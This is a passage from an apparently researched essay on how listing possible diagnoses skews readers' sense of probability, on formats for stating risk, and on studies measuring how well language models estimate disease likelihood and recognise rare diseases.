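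Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. If lists work the same way, putting "serious causes, such as a tumour or a bleed" on one line would inflate those causes less than giving each its own line.

### The pull towards equal shares

The split branch is an example of partition dependence, the tendency of judged probabilities to shift with the way possibilities are divided into items. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the result as a weighted average of the evidence and an equal share. If p is the probability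 that the evidence supports, n is the number of items and λ is the weight on equal shares,

judged probability = (1 − λ) × p + λ × (1/n)

In a list of ten items, with a weight of 0.3 on an equal split, an item with a true probability of 1% gets 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. If there are nine such items and one common cause at 91%, the nine rare causes together rise from 9% to about 33%, and the common one drops to about 67%.

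The distortion is greater for rarer items. On the same list, a one-in-ten-thousand disease gets about 3%, or 300 times its true probability, because the equal share alone contributes 3 percentage points. A reader who estimates the probability of a 0.05% disease at 3% would also wrongly place it well above a 0.2% threshold for testing.

Longer lists inflate each item less, because the equal shares are smaller. With twenty items, the 1% item rises to 2.2% instead of 3.7%. The inflation may be worst for someone who thinks about one disease at a time. The question "is it a brain tumour or not?" has two answers, so the equal share is 50%, and with a weight of 0.3 a 1% probability becomes 15.7%.

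*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reaches a similar result from different assumptions. In this model, people imagine a small number of cases, count how many have the outcome, and move their answer towards 50% because the sample is small. If the sample has N cases and the size of the correction is α, the average answer for an outcome with probability p is (N × p + α) / (N + 2α). With N = 10 and α = 1, a 1% probability becomes about 9%. The average answers add up to 100% for two possible outcomes and 117% for four, so the model can also produce the pattern in the heart attack studies without assuming that people discount whatever has no name. Those studies therefore can't show whether rare outcomes seem likelier because someone named them or because people tend to overestimate any small probability they think about.

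The weight of 0.3 is an illustration, but a recent replication gives some idea of how large the weight really is. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 Americans in a replication of four experiments from 2003. The experiments varied how many possibilities the wording of a question suggested. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, and "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven.

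| Question | Equal share under each wording | Average answer | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day is the hottest | 50% or 14% | 32% or 27% | 0.15 |
| A sports outcome | 50% or 14% | 28% or 25% | 0.08 |
| One of 30 stocks rises most | 50% or 3% | 20% or 18% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is one of five | 50% or 71% | 57% or 67% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 60% or 48% | 0.31 |

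The implied weight is the change in the average answer divided by the change in the equal share. It is rough because it assumes that everyone divided the possibilities as the wording suggested. For a 1% item in a list of ten, weights of 0.04 and 0.47 give judged probabilities of 1.4% and 5.2%. The stock question, which had the most possibilities and so is the most like a rare item in a long list, was the only one for which Ding and Feldman found no reliable effect. A printed list might have a stronger effect than a change of wording because it shows readers the division directly.

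Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, though FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records it as mixed. The effect on decisions did not replicate. In the original experiment, 23% of participants took a risky bet under the wording that made winning seem more likely, and 11% did under the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original participants had a chance of being paid for their choice and the new ones didn't, which may explain some of the difference.

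The claim about decisions therefore has less support than the claim about probabilities. Collins's *More options, more action* describes a 2025 trial by Altinger and colleagues in which doctors chose an alternative treatment more often when an alert offered several (62%) than when it offered one (44%). That fits the scan study, but the doctors may have liked one of the extra treatments better.

### Possibilities without a name

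The same experiments also support longer lists, because people who overestimate named possibilities underestimate unnamed ones. In the Stanford study, leaving three diagnoses off the list lowered the probability participants assigned to them and nearly doubled the probability assigned to gastroenteritis. A model that names only common causes of headache could leave a reader too confident that one of them is responsible.

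The pull towards equal shares has this effect too, because "something else" gets one share no matter how many diseases it covers. Suppose a list names three causes, each with a 15% probability, leaving 55% for everything else. With a weight of 0.3 on equal shares, the reader puts "something else" at 46% and each named cause at 18%. If the list omits "something else", the reader may give it even less.

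Redelmeier and colleagues advised clinicians to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail, because spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis can reduce overconfidence. They didn't conclude that doctors should make shorter lists. Hill describes what can happen when search planners don't spell out the alternatives. He says the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in reasonable time is that the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to look outside it.

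## The case for putting a probability beside each item

The arguments for long lists and for short ones both assume that readers have to guess how probable each item is. A third view is that the writer should state the probabilities. On this view, a writer can include a brain tumour among the causes of a headache, as long as they add that it is thousands of times less likely than a tension headache.

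The table shows the headache list twice, first without weights and then with them. The brain tumour figure, 1 in 10,000 people with a headache, comes from the search researchers Ryen White and Eric Horvitz, as cited in Zielinska's *What are the Chances?* (2015). The other figures are illustrative.

| Bare list | Weighted list | People out of 10,000 with a headache |
|---|---|---|
| Tension headache | Tension headache, 45% | 4,500 |
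| Migraine | Migraine, 20% | 2,000 |
| Dehydration | Dehydration, 8% | 800 |
| Lack of sleep | Lack of sleep, 6% | 600 |
| Caffeine withdrawal | Caffeine withdrawal, 4% | 400 |
| Sinus infection | Sinus infection, 3% | 300 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | Carbon monoxide poisoning, 0.05% | 5 |
| Brain tumour | Brain tumour, 0.01% | 1 |
| | Something else, 13.94% | 1,394 |
| | Total, 100% | 10,000 |

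The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the probability of any disease the writer adds has to come out of "something else". Twenty more rare diseases would lengthen the list, but together they would take up perhaps 0.2% of the total, and a reader could see that and skip them.

A reader with a threshold for action can compare it with the listed probabilities. If a test is worthwhile only above 0.2%, neither carbon monoxide poisoning nor a brain tumour qualifies, though it may still be worth asking whether anyone else at home is ill, which could point to carbon monoxide. Without the probabilities, the same reader could guess nearly 4% for a brain tumour because of the pull towards equal shares (again with a weight of 0.3).

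The writer also has to say which group the percentages describe. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, describe a patient whose doctor mentions a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from the antidepressant fluoxetine. She may expect a problem in 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the doctor meant that 30–50% of patients who take the drug have one. The table's last column avoids this confusion because its heading names the group.

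### Why words are a poor substitute

Writers usually indicate that something is improbable with a word such as "rare". *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 guides that help patients choose between treatments, and 49 of them expressed probabilities only in words in at least one section.

In 1998 the European Commission published guidelines for medicine leaflets that gave a numerical range for each of five terms for how often side effects occur. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read about a drug's side effects in either words or numbers. Many participants then estimated how probable the side effects were.

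| Term | Official meaning | How much higher estimates were with the word than with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10 points |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01% | No pooled figure |

The 10 points for "rare" are the most damaging, because everything the Commission calls rare has a probability below 0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who read a number estimated 2.1%. Giving a number removed most of the error, but 2.1% is still more than 20 times the top of the official range.

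Other words don't seem to work better. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in general practice in which "rarely" suggested a probability of 7.5% and "almost never" suggested 9.9%. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, point out that one person may take "quite unlikely" to mean 5% and another 20%, and that a "likely" snowstorm may mean something different in Minnesota than in Missouri. "Possible" sets no upper limit, since it is true of anything with a probability above zero.

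Readers don't consistently take each word to mean something more frequent than the Commission intended, so writers can't correct the misreading just by choosing milder words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients did the reverse task and chose an official term for a stated frequency. Only 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare", as the Commission would, while 34% called it "uncommon". Choosing "uncommon" suggests that they reserve "rare" for something even less frequent, which conflicts with taking "rare" to mean 18%. The format may explain part of the contradiction, since "1 in 4,000" tends to seem larger than the same probability written as a percentage.

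Words can also blur the difference between likely and unlikely items, which is what a list most needs to show. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, describe an experiment in which low probabilities seemed higher, and high probabilities lower, when given in words rather than numbers. As Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) also observe in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with probability words, so a reader can't check whether one "likely", three "possibles" and two "rares" leave any room for "something else".

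Putting a word beside the number brings back some of the error. Yang and colleagues describe a trial of 339 people in which adding the official terms to numerical ranges raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. Still, in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, readers given both words and numbers made lower and more accurate estimates than readers given only words, and the difference was greatest for low probabilities.

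Two British research groups ran all ten of the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, and in all but one the participants only imagined taking the drug. The results are consistent enough that these limitations probably don't matter much. A larger problem for supporters of weighted lists is that the trials compared numbers with words as ways of describing likelihood, and a bare list has neither.

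### Percentages on a symptom website

Zielinska compared showing people probabilities with showing them none, in an experiment for a master's thesis at North Carolina State University. The participants were 150 undergraduates with an average age of 19. They imagined having had chest pain, a headache, abdominal pain or fatigue for a few days, and looked up each symptom on a saved copy of the health website WebMD. One group of 50 saw the site's usual bar graphs of how probable each condition was, another 50 saw percentages instead, and the last 50 saw neither.

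Before and after each search, the students rated the severity of the symptom and their own anxiety. After the search, they also rated their susceptibility to two benign and two serious conditions per symptom. For headache, these were migraine, tension headache, brain tumour and meningitis. The ratings, from 1 to 7, measured agreement with statements such as "If I have abdominal pain, I am at risk for having appendicitis". Zielinska expected lower ratings when the site displayed probabilities.

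| Average susceptibility | No rates | Bar graphs | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign conditions | 4.45 | 4.68 | 4.98 |
| Serious conditions | 2.92 | 3.11 | 3.60 |
| Difference | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.38 |

Percentages made students feel more susceptible to both benign conditions (by 0.53 points) and serious ones (by 0.68), and both increases were statistically significant. Bar graphs made no reliable difference compared with showing no rates. Severity ratings rose slightly after the searches (from 3.98 to 4.13) and anxiety hardly changed, but neither result depended on the display.

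There is no sign in the averages that percentages helped students tell likely conditions from unlikely ones. The students felt more susceptible to benign conditions than to serious ones, and Zielinska takes this as evidence that they used the rates, concluding that statistics can keep people from jumping to the worst explanation. But the students who saw no rates made the same distinction, by a slightly wider margin than those who saw percentages.

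These results don't show that percentages misled the students, either. Zielinska reports only two of the percentages on the pages, 60% for food poisoning and 20% for appendicitis. A student who had assumed a 5% chance of appendicitis would be right to feel more at risk after reading 20%. A stated probability should reassure only readers who would have guessed higher, such as someone who would have put a brain tumour at 4% and sees 0.01%. The experiment can't test this, because the students never estimated probabilities and Zielinska averaged their ratings across symptoms.

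The sample limits the result further. The students were young, mostly healthy and only pretending to be ill, which may be why their anxiety didn't change. They also read 97% of the words in a medical vocabulary test correctly, so they probably found the pages easier than many patients would. Someone searching because of a real, frightening symptom might take more comfort from a low percentage, or might ignore it. Zielinska recommends repeating the experiment with people who are actually sick.

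Better evidence suggests that the way a risk is described can affect people's feelings about it even when they remember its probability. Flugstad and Windschitl asked about 240 students to imagine an operation with a 30% chance of failure. Some read about one complication that could cause the failure, and others read about three whose probabilities added up to the same 30%. Those who read about three were less optimistic (4.2 on a nine-point scale, against 4.8 to 5.0), though they weren't significantly more worried. Nine in ten students recalled the 30% correctly. Support theory would predict a drop in optimism if the students had estimated the probability themselves, but the doctor had already given it to them.

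In another of their experiments, the doctor's reasons affected optimism more than the chance of failure did. Mostly favourable reasons raised optimism by 1.2 points compared with mostly unfavourable ones, while cutting the chance of failure from 20% to 10% raised it by 0.5. A list that puts "0.01%" beside a vivid paragraph about brain tumours may therefore still frighten people.

### Counts, denominators and pictures

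Advice on communicating risk often recommends "natural frequencies" such as "3 in 1,000". Ancker and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a set of counts from one group of patients in a problem that calls for Bayes' rule, such as 10 people with a disease, 9 of whom test positive. Such counts help some people solve these problems, but they seem to have little advantage for stating a single probability. None of the five clean comparisons in the review found that a probability seemed larger or smaller to people as a percentage than as a rate such as "10 in 100".

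Probabilities below 1% may be the exception. Bonner and colleagues cite evidence that people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000, possibly because of the decimal point. This favours the last column of the headache table over the percentages. Counts become awkward when a reader wants to update a probability several times, for example after a series of tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* found that odds and likelihood ratios made this easier.

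Counts with a different denominator for each item are a bad idea. A list that reads "migraine, 1 in 5; carbon monoxide, 1 in 2,000; brain tumour, 1 in 10,000" puts the largest number beside the smallest risk. This "1 in X" format also makes probabilities seem larger. Ancker and colleagues found this effect in 16 of 22 comparisons with other formats, and the format is one of only three presentation features they found to reliably influence people's health behaviour or intentions.

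Using the same denominator throughout lets readers compare items directly. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found that people calculate more accurately when denominators match. But small denominators are easier to understand and remember, and a list containing both tension headache and brain tumour needs a large one. "4,500 in 10,000" is a clumsy way to write 45%, but "0.01 in 100" is worse. For a list with very rare items, a column showing the number of people out of 10,000 is probably the better compromise.

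Pictures have the same problem. An icon array is a grid of small figures in which the coloured ones represent the people affected. Compared with a number alone, a grid showing the whole group tends to make a probability seem smaller, and a row showing only the affected people tends to make it seem larger. However, Ancker and colleagues found that adding a full grid changed almost nothing when readers already had a number in a form such as "4 in 100". A grid of 100 figures can't show a one-in-ten-thousand risk, and a grid of 10,000 won't be legible on a phone.

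Another suggestion is to compare the risk with something familiar, such as a car accident, but the results are disappointing. In most of the comparisons that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, adding the familiar risk didn't change how probable the original risk seemed. Bonner and colleagues describe one study in which a ladder of familiar risks helped people who struggled with numbers tell high risks from low ones, and another in which familiar risks didn't help pregnant women distinguish between very small risks.

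A list with probabilities lets readers compare each item with the others, and these comparisons may work better because they concern the same symptom. In an experiment that Flugstad and Windschitl describe, women found a disease that affected 12% of women more threatening when the rate among men was 4% than when it was 20%. By the same logic, a probability of 0.01% should look smaller beside one of 45% than it does alone, though nobody seems to have tested this with a list of diagnoses.

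Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, found strong support for using the same denominator when comparing probabilities, for graphics that show the whole group, and for not expressing probabilities in words or as "1 in X". They found weaker support for adding comparisons, and they don't think any single format is best for every purpose. Zikmund-Fisher also worked on Bonner's review and both of Ancker's, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

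### Small probabilities, read and experienced

Even a reader who believes a stated probability may not act in proportion to it. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, each probability p has a decision weight w(p), which is the influence it has on the choice. Their 1992 version of the theory uses the formula

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

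with γ at about 0.69 for losses. A probability of 45% then has a weight of 42%, so people treat it roughly as they should. But 1% has a weight of 4%, carbon monoxide's 0.05% has a weight of about 0.5%, and the brain tumour's 0.01% has a weight of about 0.17%. The formula comes from choices between gambles with probabilities no lower than 1%, so the last two figures are extrapolations. Xing, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *Probability Range and Probability Distortion in a Gambling Task*, also note that when people judge proportions, which produces a similar pattern, the distortion isn't fixed.

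If the figures are roughly right, a reader with a 0.2% threshold for testing would correctly decide against a test for a brain tumour, but would want an unnecessary one for carbon monoxide. The bare list would still be worse, because a reader who guessed 4% for the tumour would presumably overweight that guess too and treat it as about 9%. Stating the probability greatly reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

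People who learn the odds from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. In experiments by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and others, some participants read the odds of each gamble, while others discovered them by trying the gambles repeatedly. The second group chose as if rare outcomes were less probable than they were, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. If 1 in 10,000 people with a headache has a brain tumour, a doctor who has seen 500 such people has a 95% chance of never having met one with a tumour.

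A doctor and a patient could therefore accept the same 0.01% probability and disagree about whether it deserves attention. The finding may not carry over from gambles to diagnosis. In the study of 250 imaginary patients that Kahneman and Tversky cited, people who learned from cases gave the rarer disease too much weight, but that disease wasn't very rare, since it affected a quarter of the patients.

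### False precision

The obvious objection to a weighted list is that its numbers look like measurements. Nobody has established that 13.94% of headaches have a cause outside the eight on the list, and the figure has two decimals only so that the column adds up to 100%. A writer should print "about 14%" and accept a total slightly off 100%. Rounding also makes the figures easier to remember. Ancker and colleagues describe a large study in which people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each extra decimal place. But for an item that would round to zero, "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is better than "0%".

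The objection is more serious when the writer doesn't know a probability even to within a factor of ten, but a rough range is often enough for a decision. If the probability of a brain tumour is between 0.003% and 0.03%, the whole range is below a 0.2% threshold, so the reader can decide against a test. If the probability of carbon monoxide poisoning is between 0.01% and 0.25%, the range crosses the threshold, so the reader knows it's worth finding out more. The reader of a bare list still has to act on some estimate of how likely each item is, probably with less information than the writer has.

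Whether the writer should print the range is less clear. Bonner and colleagues advise caution, because people can find ranges unpleasant and hard to understand. In five of the twelve comparisons in Ancker and colleagues' review, showing uncertainty made a risk seem more probable or more worrying, and in most of the others it made no difference. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment with 134 people in which single figures led to more accurate estimates than ranges for two of four side effects of the cancer drug tamoxifen. A rounded figure with a short note that it is rough may be the safest choice, since verbal explanations of uncertainty did not change how probable a risk seemed in the few studies that tried them.

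Sometimes even an order-of-magnitude estimate isn't possible. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, a review of 413 experiments by Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, argues that probability theory suits only shallow and medium uncertainty. Percentages suit an ordinary headache, for which researchers can count cases, better than an untried business plan, though a model may not produce good figures even for headaches. The European Commission's scheme for side effects has a sixth category, "not known", for frequencies that nobody can estimate from the available data, and a weighted list could use the same entry.

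## How well models' medical lists reflect how common diseases are

A weighted list is useful only if its probabilities are roughly right. Researchers can check a model's figures by describing a patient, asking how likely a disease is, and comparing the answer with what studies have found in similar patients.

### Doctors and GPT-4 on the same four patients

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care to estimate the probability of disease in four cases. A 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening breathlessness might have pneumonia. A 45-year-old woman at an annual check-up had no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors. A 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and a normal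 heart tracing might have cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty passing it, which pointed to harmless bacteria rather than a urinary tract infection. A panel of physicians worked out the correct probability range for each case from systematic reviews and other studies.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues later gave the same cases to OpenAI's GPT-4. They ran each case 100 times because the model's answers vary. The table shows the pretest probabilities, which are those estimated before any test result.

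| Disease | Reference range | Clinicians' median | GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |

The clinicians overestimated all four diseases and GPT-4 overestimated three. (GPT-4's median for breast cancer may be 2%, since Rodman and colleagues also report that the middle half of its answers ran from 2% to 2%, and a median can't lie outside that range.) GPT-4 had the smaller average error in every case, including the urinary infection, where its median was further from the truth than the clinicians' but its answers varied less, so fewer of them were far off.

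Average error in percentage points can make large relative errors on rare diseases look small. An answer of 1% for breast cancer is less than one point too high but about four times the true figure. For the urinary infection, GPT-4's answer of 26% was at least 26 times the true figure. Rodman and colleagues think this happened because the question presented the case as a urinary tract infection and GPT-4 answered as if that were correct. Some of the clinicians noticed that the case wasn't a urinary tract infection.

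The pull towards equal shares may explain some of these errors, since a yes-or-no question about one disease draws answers towards 50%. But it can't explain pneumonia, where the true value was about a third and both medians were well above 50%. Representativeness fits this case better, because a feverish smoker with a cough looks like a typical pneumonia patient.

An error in the pretest probability also affects every later estimate. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of breast cancer by 13 to 33. If we start from the clinicians' estimate of 5% and multiply the odds by 20, we get 51%, close to their median answer of 50% for a woman with a positive result. Starting from 0.25%, the same factor gives about 5%, which is within the reference range of 3–9%. The starting figure alone could therefore account for the clinicians' error, although Morgan and colleagues calculate that the typical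 clinician also gave the mammogram somewhat too much weight. GPT-4 started from a lower pretest estimate than the clinicians and reached 8% after the positive result.

The model did much worse with a positive stress test for cardiac ischaemia. It estimated the probability of ischaemia at 69%, when the reference range was 2–11%. The clinicians' median estimate was 70%. Such errors can lead to unnecessary treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, the smoker's probability of pneumonia was 10–19%, but 72.5% of the clinicians said they would still prescribe antibiotics.

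GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested nine newer models on 1,050 published case reports. They revealed the findings one at a time and let the model either choose among ten diagnoses or wait for more findings. They also measured the model's internal probability for each diagnosis. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The expected calibration error at the moment of choosing was 31 to 78 percentage points without reasoning and 40 to 90 with it. Reasoning also made the models choose too early, before the findings had ruled out the alternatives, in at least 94% of cases.

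These models clearly put too much probability on one diagnosis. The experiment can't show whether they neglected base rates, though, because how often a disease appears in journal case reports is weak evidence of how often it appears in a clinic.

### Frequency in text and frequency in patients

The same mismatch affects the text that models learn from. People don't write about diseases in proportion to the number of patients, and the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

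odds in text = odds among patients × ratio of writing rates

In the first section's example, disease A affects 1 in 10,000 people and disease B affects 1 in 50. Suppose authors write one article for every 100 patients with A and one for every 100,000 with B. In a population of ten million, A has 1,000 patients and 10 articles, while B has 200,000 patients and 2 articles. A appears in five times as many articles even though B is 200 times as common.

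Collections of published cases can heavily overrepresent the rarest diseases. Phenopacket Store contains records of 10,374 patients, mostly with genetic diseases, compiled from published reports. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sorted these patients by how common their diseases are. They found 4,780 with "ultra-rare" diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and only 1,167 with less rare ones. The prevalence of the other patients' diseases is undocumented. The balance is very different among living patients, since Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated that just 390 diseases account for more than 98% of people with a rare disease. How well known a disease is also affects how often it appears in the collection. The 1,167 patients with less rare diseases had 81 different conditions, but 405 of them had neurofibromatosis type 1.

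A model doesn't have to reproduce these proportions, because its training text also includes textbooks and articles that state how common diseases are. That may be why GPT-4 came fairly close on breast cancer, whose incidence by age appears in many articles. For an obscure disease, the training text may include a few case reports and no prevalence figure.

*Cross-Care* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) examined which racial and gender groups writers mention alongside each disease in training text, and compared this with models' output and with the groups that actually have the disease in the United States. Chen and colleagues found substantial mismatches between the models' answers and real prevalence. Both papers are about who gets a given disease, whereas a patient with a headache needs to know which of several diseases is most likely. A model could be right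 about one of these and wrong about the other.

Models can also exaggerate a real difference in frequency. Major depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so 60 to 67% of the patients are women. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), the models assigned almost every psychiatric case to a woman. The researchers argue that prevalence can't explain such a lopsided result, but it could if the models named the more likely sex every time, which is the best way to maximise correct answers when only one answer is allowed. A model that picked diagnoses this way would always put the most common candidate first, even if it was only slightly more common than the next.

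### Accuracy on rarer and rarer diseases

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models recognise rare diseases when the patient has one. They drew 2,000 patients from the collection and gave each model a list of each patient's standardised findings, such as "seizures" or "short stature". The model returned five ranked diseases with its confidence in each. The table shows how often some of the systems ranked the correct disease first.

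| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The gap was much smaller for larger and newer models. Mistral-7B was 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning was only 2.2 times as accurate. The reasoning version failed to return an answer for some of the harder cases, which makes its result look slightly better than it should. The test included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how the best current systems would do.

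Even a system with perfect base rates would be less accurate on rare diseases than on common ones, because it should rank the more common disease first when a patient's findings fit two equally well. The last row of the table shows a conventional program that compares the patient's findings with stored disease profiles and ignores prevalence. Its score suggests that the findings were often distinctive enough to identify an ultra-rare disease, and that the small models failed to use them. But the same curator wrote many of the patient records and many of the profiles, which makes matching easier. Under the strictest correction for this, the program's score on ultra-rare diseases drops from 25.6% to 5.2%, about the level of the best small models.

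Readers couldn't use stated confidence to spot the weak answers. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the expected calibration error rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Better confidence scores couldn't have made the small models reliable, because so few of their answers were right. If 4.6% of first answers are correct, even a perfect method of choosing the most trustworthy tenth of cases would leave more than half of that tenth wrong.

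Much of the small models' apparent skill with less rare diseases also comes from a few well-known ones, such as neurofibromatosis, that dominate the group. When Jiang and colleagues weighted each disease equally, instead of each patient, the models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stayed below 5%, so the ratio between the two accuracies fell from between 9 and 25 to between 2 and 6.

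Models might miss rare diseases because few people have them or because few people have written about them. Jiang and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they used the number of patients with each disease in their collection as a stand-in for how much people have written about it. Among diseases with the same number of recorded patients, 95% of the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. When they paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one that had a similar number of patients, the gap was slightly larger than before. That would suggest prevalence is the reason, but there were only 13 pairs, and the number of patients in one collection may be a poor guide to the amount of text on the internet.

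RareArena, another benchmark study, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but instead followed how often a disease appeared in PubMed, an index of medical articles. Jiang and colleagues reply that RareArena's cases came from published reports of the kind models train on, so a very rare disease could still be well covered. They accept that neither study separates the two explanations.

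How much a reader should trust the order of a list depends on why the model ranks some diseases low. Ranking a disease low because few people have it is roughly what Bayes' rule requires, but ranking it low because few people have written about it could put two equally common diseases at opposite ends of the list. Accuracy falls when each disease counts equally, so a disease's fame probably affects its rank. A model could therefore mention famous rare diseases too often and miss obscure ones that are just as probable.

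### Real hospital notes

Published cases also tend to leave out most of the clutter in a hospital record. Ao and colleagues (2025) used curated case reports of this kind to compare models on rare diseases. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, built a test from real hospital notes instead. They sampled 1,000 patients from a large hospital database and used software to find mentions of rare diseases. Four medical students then checked the results, and at least three had to agree that a patient had the disease. This left 145 patients with 192 rare diseases between them.

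Eiz AlDin and colleagues extracted about 128 findings per patient and asked five openly available models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first 20% of the time and included it in its top ten 40% of the time. The weakest included it in its top ten 23% of the time. The researchers note that their top-ten scores were about 35% lower than those in an earlier study, which had used standard diagnosis codes to identify rare diseases.

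The models missed most of the diseases even though the instructions had ruled out every common disease. They would presumably have missed more if they had also had to fit common diseases into the same ten places. Most patients had at least one finding that the disease's standard profile mentions, so too little information usually wasn't the problem. The models did better when a patient had many such findings and worse when the case was ambiguous.

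Some of the difficulty comes from the study's design, because a hospital patient's 128 findings may come from several illnesses, and the rare disease in the notes may be unrelated to most of them. The models are also older and smaller than the current leading ones. Still, the result is evidence that models don't always lean towards rare diagnoses.

The sample also shows how much a base rate depends on the population. Rare diseases affect an estimated 3.5 to 5.9% of people worldwide, but the students confirmed a rare disease in 14.5% of these hospital patients. A model that used the worldwide figure on a hospital ward would give rare diseases too little weight.

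### One wrong item spoils the list

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) is the most critical recent study of models' lists. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages, from a differential diagnosis through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models did worst on differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

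The manual's questions ask readers to select every option that applies, and an answer counted as "failed" unless it included all the correct options and none of the incorrect ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in about 20% of its attempts (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would still fail about 40% of its attempts.

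Other figures in the study suggest that many of the failures were near misses. Every model's average accuracy over all questions was between 81 and 90%, and differential diagnosis questions scored only about 8 points lower than those about which tests to order. Such scores seem unlikely if most of the differentials were badly wrong. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* nevertheless reported that more than 80% of the time, the models couldn't provide "appropriate" differentials. In an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the researcher Marc Succi described differential diagnosis as part of an "art of medicine" that AI can't currently replicate. The failure rate only weakly supports either statement.

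The failure rate doesn't distinguish between adding diseases that didn't belong and leaving out ones that did, which is the most important distinction for the debate over long and short lists. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too soon, which would mean omissions, but their main results divide the failures by type of question and by the patient's age and sex, not by type of error. The scoring may also have missed some additions. Medical students matched each model's free-text answer to the manual's fixed options, so a far-fetched disease that wasn't among the options may not have counted as an error.

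The family doctor Susana Manso García praised the study's design in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), but she pointed out that the models may have seen the public cases in training and that grading by students is partly subjective. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings and web search switched off, so the results are a baseline, and people using current models with those features may get better lists.

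### Test cases chosen for being hard

Most tests of diagnosis use cases that somebody thought worth publishing, and this can reward a model for ignoring base rates. In the first section's example, 90 people in a million had the symptoms because of rare disease A and 2,000 had them because of common disease B. If a journal published one in ten of the A cases, because they are interesting, and one in 2,000 of the B cases, it would publish nine cases of A and one of B.

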